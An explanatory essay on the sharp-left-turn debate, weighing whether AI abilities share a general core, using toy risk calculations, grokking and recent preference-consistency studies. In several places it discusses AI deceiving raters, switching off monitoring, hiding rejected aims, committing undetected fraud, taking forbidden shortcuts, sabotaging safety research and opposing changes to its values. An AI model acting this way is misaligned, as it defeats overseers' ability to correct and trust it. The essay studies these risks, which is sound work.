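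Another objection is that feedback works on values too, because developers train models on what people prefer. A commenter replied that this feedback enforces the loss function, which isn't quite what people want, since an AI can also earn good ratings by deceiving the raters. A second commenter added that developers can replace a bad training signal once they notice the problem, but whatever they use to notice problems is also a signal, and people often can't tell that something went wrong even in hindsight. This problem applies to all four kinds of system.

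### What becomes less likely

If an AI's abilities do not share a single core, there is less reason to expect them all to improve at once. Pope thinks an AI needs data from each new field. He gives the example that making the gene-editing tool CRISPR did not teach its developers how to build molecular machines. Filan replied that learning from data is a general skill, which people can improve and use in any field. Pope agreed and expects AIs to surpass people at it, but he thinks they will still need the data.

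If he is right, people get a chance to keep up. An AI that has to run experiments leaves results that its overseers can use to help judge its plans. This depends on people reading the results, which may be difficult if thousands of AIs are producing them. Another reason people could keep up, from Kumar's list of objections, is that companies already work hard on every valuable field, so progress in each should look fairly smooth, and developers can try their alignment methods on slightly weaker AIs first.

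If there is no separable core, an AI's goals also can't vary independently of its capabilities. In a shard-based AI, the training that teaches a skill also teaches the AI what to value while using it. Developers have some influence over those values because they design the training, but careless training instills values too, as it did in the models that learned to cheat and also tried to sabotage safety research.

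### A toy calculation

The remaining change is that no single planner overrides every restraint. A toy calculation with invented numbers shows how much this might matter. Suppose that a harmful act in a new domain takes five skills. In an AI with a core, all five carry over together with a probability of 0.6, and one restraint stands in the way, which fails with a probability of 0.5. The probability of the act is then

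0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30.

In a bundle, each skill carries over separately with a probability of 0.6. Each also has its own restraint, and any one of these is enough to stop the act. All five skills have to carry over and all five restraints have to fail, so the probability is

0.6<sup>5</sup> × 0.5<sup>5</sup> = 0.078 × 0.031 = 0.0024.

The act is more than 100 times less likely in the bundle. But this result depends heavily on how the restraints work:

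| | One shared restraint | Five restraints, all must fail | Five restraints, one failure is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills carry over together | 0.30 | 0.019 | 0.58 |
| Skills carry over separately | 0.039 | 0.0024 | 0.075 |

Separating the skills makes the act about 8 times less likely, and separating the restraints makes it 16 times less likely if each restraint can stop the act on its own. If one failed restraint is enough to allow the act, the bundle's figure rises to 0.075. One failure could be enough if, say, it let the AI switch off its monitoring, so that the other restraints no longer mattered.

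The calculation also assumes that the restraints fail independently, but there is evidence that they don't. Models that learn one bad habit often acquire others, and *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) treats narrow failure, in which a model learns only the one habit, as harder to produce. According to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview, Owain Evans, who worked on the original discovery of this effect, also suspects a change in the character that the model is playing. Such a change could remove many restraints at once. If there is a 10% chance that it removes all five, and they otherwise fail independently as before, the probability that all five fail rises from 0.031 to about 0.13. The probability of the act rises to 0.01, about four times the original figure.

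A shared cause can also work in the developers' favour. Pope describes a small network trained to tell whether points lay inside a circle. When it was trained on another point near the edge, it tended to change the circle's radius instead of denting the edge at that point. If restraints behave like this, a correction made in one situation affects them in many, strengthening them if the correction is right and weakening them if it is mistaken.

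Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that restraints in a bundle hold half the time. A shard has an effect only in contexts that activate it. If an AI learned not to interfere with its operators while writing code, that restraint may not activate in a biology laboratory, for the same reason that the AI's skills may not carry over there. If each restraint fails 90% of the time, the bundle's figure is 0.078 × 0.59 = 0.046, almost 20 times the original.

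An AI may also get many chances. Over 1,000 independent opportunities, a probability of 0.0024 becomes

1 − (1 − 0.0024)<sup>1000</sup> = 0.91.

This would make the bundle hardly safer than the core in the long run. But 1,000 copies of the same model are not independent opportunities, because if the model lacks one of the five skills, every copy lacks it. The total risk stays much closer to 0.0024 until developers train a new model or the copies start to learn. The 91% is more realistic for many different models in many different situations.

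Even if the opportunities are independent, the bundle gives developers more warning. On average, the harmful act happens once in about 410 opportunities, and at least one restraint fails in nearly 400 of those. Developers can learn from these failures if they recognise them as warnings and can fix the cause. The AI with a core commits the act after about three opportunities, which leaves its developers hardly any failures to learn from. So if there is no core, it becomes more important whether Krakovna and colleagues are right in their third claim, that people will fail to respond in time.

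### Progress without a single mind

A bundle might still go far beyond its training by running Byrnes's loop of generating, selecting and building on ideas, since a group of collaborating AIs could run it as well as a single mind. AI agents can now do a limited version of this. In 2026, Anthropic had agents propose methods for reducing ten alignment failures, such as deception, in AI models, and compare them using a measurable score. The best methods outperformed ideas from experienced researchers, and the best one against deception also worked on a model 4.5 times larger. These agents may well share a great deal of machinery, but the process doesn't depend on it, because an agent can use a method that scores well however another agent came up with it.

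This selection depends on a score, though, and many fields don't have one. A group of AIs without the discernment that Byrnes describes could go very far in software, mathematics or chip design, but much less far in military strategy. This only partly limits the sharp left turn, because experiments can serve the same purpose as a score in biology, one of the fields that Soares worries about.

Byrnes considers the hopeful possibility that good motives would last through the loop because an AI would apply its inventiveness only to its assigned task, such as a problem in protein design, and not to finding new ways to satisfy its own drives. He asks how developers would ensure this. He also reports Soares's argument that the loop requires an AI to think about its own thinking, and that this leads it to rethink its aims, but he isn't sure whether to accept it.

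That argument is weaker for a group of narrow agents, none of which needs to reflect on what it wants. But selection can get around restraints even if no agent reflects or plans to override them. Suppose one agent in 50 takes a forbidden shortcut, the shortcut improves the score, and the others build on the best results so far. Soon most of the group's work relies on the shortcut, though the other 49 agents would never have taken it. The developers would have to check the results for such shortcuts as well as train the agents not to take them.

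### Whether a good goal would last

Separability could also help developers, because if a goal can stay the same while abilities change, a good goal can too. Thane Ruthenis argues in *Goal Alignment Is Robust To the Sharp Left Turn* (2022) that a sufficiently safe goal would persist if it were in place before the turn. People who worry about deceptive AIs assume that an AI will protect a bad goal from its trainers, and an AI with a good goal would have the same reason to protect it.

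Ruthenis even thinks the turn is a good thing, because without it, training could go on changing an AI's goal up to superintelligence, and developers would have to keep that goal on course in a mind they could no longer understand. With the turn, they only need to align an AI of roughly human ability, which then takes over the job. This is still very hard, and Ruthenis lists three unsolved problems: specifying a good goal, getting it into the AI, and making sure the AI applies it properly once it understands the world differently.

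Krakovna and colleagues worked out a similar plan in the second part of their series, in November 2022. Developers first look for a model that has beneficial goals and can reason about them, and the model then preserves those goals through the transition. The good goals have to come first because a model that understands its own situation while its goals are still bad may hide them. If the plan works, it no longer matters whether other alignment techniques fail during the transition. A model that expected the transition to spoil its goals could also decline to go through it.

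The plan relies on separability, and it could fail if all capabilities arrive at the same time, because the ability to think about one's goals would then come too late to protect them. Krakovna and colleagues think this ability will probably come earlier, since predicting how one's goals might change is easier than achieving them. This is more plausible if capabilities are a bundle of abilities that develop at different times.

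The main objection to the plan is that an AI may keep its old goal and still stop doing what people want. A commenter on the second post argued that doing what people wanted was never the best way to achieve the old goal, and only looked like it while the AI had few options. For example, a trading program whose goal is money serves its owner as long as all it can do is trade. Once it can also commit fraud without anyone noticing, the same goal leads it to commit fraud. Another commenter hoped such a program might realise that money only stands for what people want, but knowing this wouldn't make the program value what people want over money, and it would have to choose money to preserve its goal.

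Krakovna and colleagues answered that extending a goal correctly is part of preserving it. They expect an AI that really wants to be helpful to ask people how to apply its goal in a new situation. This answer is reasonable, but most of the difficulty is now in the first step, finding a model that wants to be helpful rather than one that wants something that has so far coincided with being helpful.

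Human history doesn't settle whether goals last. Ruthenis offered it as evidence that they do, arguing that people still care about much the same things as their ancestors. A commenter pointed out that people 500 years ago burned cats alive for entertainment, and accused those who see continuity of counting only the values that happened to last. Others replied that people in the past mostly wanted what we want, such as safety and happiness, but pursued it by different means. In a later comment, apparently by Ruthenis, the writer held the original claim less strongly, because shard theory suggests that even two people alive today would end up with different utility functions if they worked out all their values.

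A shard-based AI may have no single goal to preserve. Turner's plan for building one, *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, uses a standard toy problem, getting an AI to value diamonds, which are easier to define than human welfare. He hopes for an AI with a strong diamond shard among others, because he considers making it care about diamonds alone "extremely hard and anti-natural". Soares objected in *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* that training focused on diamonds would produce an unintelligent diamond-seeking robot rather than general intelligence.

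A reply to Soares under the same post argues that this kind of mind would preserve its goals. Suppose the AI mostly bases its decisions on whether they lead to more diamonds. If it considers adopting new values that would produce none, it rejects them because adopting them would lead to fewer diamonds. This requires only a diamond shard that is active and strong during the decision, not a utility function.

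This works better for wants than for restraints. A liking for diamonds is relevant to any plan that affects how many diamonds there will be, so it is likely to be active when the AI considers changing itself. A habit of not resisting shutdown may be active only when somebody is about to shut the AI down. If the AI revises how it works at another time, it could drop that habit, and none of its other values would give it a reason not to.

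## Whether training turns a bundle into a core

A defender of the sharp left turn argument can accept that the models of 2026 are bundles. On this view, the turn happens when further training replaces the bundle with something more unified, so evidence about present models can't rule it out. But the defender then has to explain how training would do this.

### How one mechanism could replace many

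A review of Soares's post on LessWrong describes one way training could turn a bundle into a core. Early in reinforcement learning, a network contains a loose collection of rules of thumb that together roughly pursue some goals. Training strengthens the rules that help most. Those that plan towards distant results help on many tasks, so they gain influence, and the whole network behaves more and more like them. The network might instead switch abruptly to a single coherent planner.

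The reviewer mainly worries about what happens to the goals. A planner stores its goals differently from a loose collection, which stores them in many places. Training favours the planner because it scores higher, but a planner with other goals could score just as high. So nothing copies the old goals into the planner, even if they were good. The reviewer admits to not understanding the problem well.

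Small networks sometimes make an abrupt switch, which researchers at OpenAI named "grokking" in 2022. The best-understood example is clock arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around at a limit, so that 9 + 5 = 2 on a 12-hour clock. In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues set the limit at 113 and trained a small network on about 30% of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon memorized these but got nearly all the others wrong. After thousands of passes through the data, it began to get the others right too. It had learned to treat numbers as angles and add them by turning around a circle.

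Training in these experiments penalises large weights, which helps explain the switch from memorizing to a rule. Each memorized sum adds to the penalty, while the penalty for a rule stays the same however many sums it covers. Suppose that memorizing adds 1 unit of penalty per sum and the rule adds 2,000 units in total. The rule then has a larger penalty than memorizing for 1,000 sums but a smaller one for 4,000. In later work at Google DeepMind, networks that had learned the rule went back to memorizing when researchers trained them further on few enough sums.

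Grokking shows that training can replace a bundle with a general method, but only in a tiny network that learns one operation. Claude 3.5 Haiku has seen far more arithmetic and still adds by combining rough estimates with memorized last digits. Unlike sums, goals also have no right answer for training to find. However, a planner that replaced a model's habits would probably form from parts the network already had, including its ideas of what an assistant should do, so some of the old aims might survive.

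Training might instead find a better way of learning. An AI that keeps notes and improves its own methods can go on learning after its developers stop adjusting its weights. Their alignment training would not cover what it learned afterward, much as genes don't determine what people learn from books. For now, people can read such notes if the AI writes them in ordinary language.

### Whether hard research unsettles trained motives

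A bundle could also become more unified by thinking about itself. Soares expects any AI capable of important research to do this. Holden Karnofsky summarises a long exchange between them about it in *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023), and thinks Soares could be right but is probably overconfident.

They discussed a training plan that Karnofsky chose because it was simple and comparatively safe. Developers take a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and train it with perhaps ten rounds of reinforcement learning to act exactly as a particular alignment researcher, Alice, would. Both agree that a fully faithful imitation of Alice would be safe.

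Soares liked a picture of the AI as a changing group of "mini-AIs", each of which promotes one pattern and gains influence when it predicts well. This is a bundle, so his argument doesn't have to start from a core. In his example, the AI learns to predict Alice as she decodes the neurons in a network. The first patterns are shallow, such as that Alice moves on to another neuron when she finishes one. But once she has decoded every neuron, she has no instructions for what to do next. To predict her then, the AI needs patterns that are useful almost anywhere, like working out what the real problem is, keeping options open and removing obstacles. Without them it would wander, perhaps decoding the first neuron again.

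Someone working at the edge of what is known also has to ask what they are trying to do and why. Soares thinks it is hard to separate revising a research plan to fit one's larger goals from revising the goals themselves. An AI can revise its goals just by developing new concepts and starting to think in new ways, as people do, without rewriting its own code. Soares notes that societies that do a lot of radically new thinking tend to go through big cultural changes.

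He expects restraints to do badly in this process. Human writing contains many examples of people making plans, but few of what a decent person does with the power to conquer the world. Alice doesn't murder people for their money, but a sensible person who secretly wanted to take over the world wouldn't either, because it would hurt their chances. The AI can therefore predict Alice's behaviour without learning why she behaves well.

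Karnofsky disagrees. He thinks avoiding obviously terrible actions is a low bar that a realistic amount of training might clear. He also thinks an AI could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways" and without reflecting in a way that changes it much. Soares was about 85% confident in his view, while Karnofsky could imagine someone reaching 70% after a lot more thought.

Soares's 85% confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game, in which one player proposes ways for the AI to go wrong and the other names training examples that would have prevented them. This is a weak basis because, as he conceded, the players would be making everything up, and he and Karnofsky each expected to win.

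A later reviewer thought neither side had a decisive case but found the danger too serious to ignore. The reviewer argued that even purely mental work requires planning how to think, and reported that working on alignment had led to a lot of reflection about values. They also doubted that an accurate imitation of a person would be safe, since plenty of people would abuse unlimited power.

Rethinking methods seems easier to separate from rethinking aims than Soares allows, at least when somebody else sets the goal. A mathematician who gives up on an approach still wants to prove the theorem. AI has now proved long-standing conjectures, apparently without questioning whether to prove them. But alignment research may be different, because part of the work is deciding what counts as a good result.

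Karnofsky thought Soares should become less confident if AIs trained by roughly the methods of 2023 became the main contributors to serious alignment papers while still seeming silly in many ways and showing little sign of reflection. Karnofsky would move toward Soares's view if AIs often led research about as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but did no such alignment work.

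Anthropic's agents come fairly close to passing the test, since their methods for reducing alignment failures beat ideas from experienced researchers. However, the agents had a score to improve, while Soares expects the trouble to start when nobody can specify the next step. He also said he considers a lot of celebrated alignment work hopeless, so he may not accept the same papers as evidence.

### The cost of generality

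There is also pressure toward specialization. In *Orthogonality is expensive*, Beren Millidge argues that a system able to pursue any goal equally well needs far more computation than a specialized one. The general system has to know about everything that could matter to any goal and search for a plan each time. A system trained for one purpose can ignore everything irrelevant to it and learn directly what to do.

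For example, a robot that can make four different moves at each step, and plans ten steps ahead, has 4<sup>10</sup> = 1,048,576 sequences to compare. A robot that has learned which way to turn at each junction needs one look-up, because its developers did the search once, during training. What it learned might be useless for another goal, but nobody who needs only one job done will spend extra computation on that flexibility. Millidge expects real systems to settle between the two extremes. How quickly the required computation rises with generality would then help determine whether the future contains one very general AI, several, or many specialists.

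This argument is strongest for repetitive work. A model has no ready-made habits for a new problem, and many customers want new problems solved. Developers already spend heavily on models that reason at length before they answer. But even a planner needs shortcuts, as Wentworth's critics pointed out, so cost pressure seems more likely to produce a general planner that relies on many specialized habits than a pure planner or a pure bundle of habits.

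### The obliqueness thesis

Jessica Taylor, formerly a researcher at MIRI, doubts that more training would produce a clean division between beliefs and goals. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor calls a part of a mind orthogonal if it stays the same as intelligence grows, and diagonal if it converges on the same result in every sufficiently intelligent mind. Taylor thinks that minds mostly contain oblique parts, which change with intelligence but don't converge in this way, whereas the usual picture is that goals are orthogonal and beliefs are diagonal.

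One reason is that a more intelligent mind uses different concepts. Someone might value free will, then learn physics and no longer be sure what that value refers to. Even "paperclip" is a natural category for a mind of roughly human ability but an odd one for a mind that thinks in terms of particles. Thinking also makes people notice when they treat similar cases differently, and they often change their values to remove the inconsistency.

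Another reason is that the same behaviour can fit different combinations of beliefs and values. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella is worth 8 to them in rain and 2 in dry weather, and leaving it at home is worth 0 in rain and 6 in dry weather. The umbrella's expected value is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 2 = 5, compared with 3 for leaving it, so they take it. A second person thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, a chance of 2/3, but cares half as much about what happens in the rain. Taking the umbrella is then worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 2 = 3.33, and leaving it is worth 2. Both values are two thirds of the first person's, and in general the two people will make the same choices.

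Taylor considers this one of the weaker arguments, and it has an obvious gap, because we could ask both people how likely rain is, and only one would say 50%. Training an AI on predictions similarly fixes its beliefs separately from its choices. The argument about concepts is harder to answer.

If Taylor is right, growing ability will change the goal, so the premise that a general structure leaves the goal open is false as Soares words it, but the conclusion could still be true. The researcher Wei Dai replied to Taylor that alignment matters as much as ever unless all superintelligences end up with the same values. An AI whose restraints change as it adopts new concepts could still fail to carry those restraints over to the new concepts, even though its goals were never separable from its abilities.

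*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 post that builds on Taylor's, accepts that strange minds are possible but denies that an AI would keep a stupid goal through open-ended reflection. That denial, if correct, would count against the paperclip maximizer, but it would not show that the AI's new goal was good for people.

### Whether preferences become more consistent

A planner with a single utility function has consistent preferences, so if training is turning bundles into planners, models' choices should become more consistent as they improve. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested this in 23 language models. They asked each model to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, from a list of 500. They then fitted a formula in which each outcome *x* has an average utility *μ*<sub>*x*</sub>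 and a variance *σ*<sub>*x*</sub>²:

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*<sub>*x*</sub> − *μ*<sub>*y*</sub>) / √(*σ*<sub>*x*</sub>² + *σ*<sub>*y*</sub>²)).

Here Φ turns a distance into a probability. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models' preferences better. Those preferences also formed fewer cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices among three outcomes would form a cycle a quarter of the time, but in the largest models the rate was below 1%. Larger models were also more opposed to having their values changed, as Soares would expect, though Mazeika and colleagues don't claim that any model resists such changes in practice.

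These models only stated preferences, whereas *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models begin the task they chose. More capable models again had fewer cycles when choosing between questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). For choices between professional tasks, the correlation weakened to −0.25 after the team excluded models that tended to choose an option by its position.

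Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, used a stricter test. They wrote 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome from worst to best, and compared every version with 30 other outcomes. A model passes a comparison if it never chooses a better version less often than a worse one. For three sizes of GPT-5.4, the pass rates were:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
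|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| Standard (largest) | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Time to reason helped more than size, and the largest model was not the most consistent. But the test is strict, because a single dip in six steps counts as a failure. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time would pass only 74% of comparisons (0.95<sup>6</sup>), which is about Mini's best score. These results therefore conflict less with those of Mazeika and colleagues than they seem to, but they are still evidence against the idea that consistency simply grows with scale.

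The remaining inconsistency could come from random noise around one ranking or from several rankings. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) repeatedly asked seven models to compare jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. If a model has one noisy ranking and chooses A over B 60% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should choose A over C at least 70% of the time. The models broke this rule more than noise could explain.

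Several rankings often fitted the choices better than one. On the moral dilemmas, it took the equivalent of almost five rankings to fit DeepSeek-R1 14B's choices and only one to fit Gemma 4 31B's, though Gemma 4's choices about jokes took about three. This looks like a bundle in which different rankings guide different choices. But DeepSeek-R1's choices about half-lives also took about four rankings, and half-lives have a right answer, so some of the rankings may come from patchy knowledge rather than conflicting values.

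Even a consistent ranking of outcomes might not motivate a model. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted rankings that predicted 94.4% of seven models' held-out choices. They asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts and other texts for a competition in which a sponsor would fund a given outcome if the model won. Judges who didn't know the outcome preferred the text written for a high-ranked outcome 51.2% of the time, which is close to chance. Urging the model to try hard raised the corresponding figure to 76.8%.

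The models may not have believed in the sponsor, but they wrote worse texts when its cause was harmful, so they weren't ignoring it entirely. Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, also found inconsistent effects in a game where earning the most points brought a penalty, such as shutdown. The size of the stakes had a statistically significant effect on the model's choices in 23 of 48 combinations of model and scenario.

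### Whether errors become more systematic

If a model is becoming a planner with the wrong goal, its failures should increasingly point in the same direction. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested this by giving models the same problem at least 30 times. A model that always picks the same wrong answer has a bias, while one that picks a different answer each time has variance. They divided the total error accordingly:

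error = bias² + variance,

and called variance / error the model's "error-incoherence". It is 0 if every mistake is systematic and 1 if none is.

Hägele and colleagues found that errors on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety were less systematic when models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was true even when they compared shorter and longer attempts at the same problem. In larger versions of Qwen3, errors were more systematic on easy questions and less systematic on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. The researchers concluded that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

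The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* argues that the measure is a poor indicator of danger. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would score almost exactly 1, even though it would hardly ever make mistakes. The post adds that larger models were at least as consistent as smaller ones in most of the experiments. A member of the research team replied that some of the writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, and that the team had studied only whether a model repeats its errors across attempts. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* argues that the measure combines failures with different causes.

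The criticism about danger is persuasive. The tasks have known answers, so most errors reflect a lack of ability, and a planner with one fixed goal could make scattered mistakes while working towards it. Models may also reason longer on questions with several defensible answers. The study is fair evidence that long tasks still lead models to make scattered mistakes, but it can't show whether a single goal is forming.

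### What each side should expect

As training grows, someone who expects a core to form and someone who expects bundles to last should predict different results:

| What to measure | A core is forming | The system stays a bundle |
|---|---|---|
| Training in one field | Improves skills even in fields the model has rarely seen | Helps mainly in fields it already knows |
| Choices on value ladders | Become consistent on every topic as models grow | Stay uneven across topics and models |
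| Offers of preferred outcomes | Start to improve the model's work | Make little difference |
| Specialized parts of the network | Fade as one mechanism takes over their work | Remain, and new skills reuse them |
| Open-ended research | Leads AIs to question the aims they were given | Changes their methods but not their aims |

Most of these results would show only that a core exists. An AI could have perfectly consistent preferences that match what its developers intended, so the last row matters most for alignment. It may also be the last to change, because an AI that came to reject its aims might hide this.

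Looking inside the network could give an earlier warning. Nanda and colleagues found that a network trained on clock arithmetic had been gradually forming the general rule long before its answers improved. But they could measure the rule's growth only because they had already worked out the rule, and nobody yet knows what a general planner would look like inside a large model.
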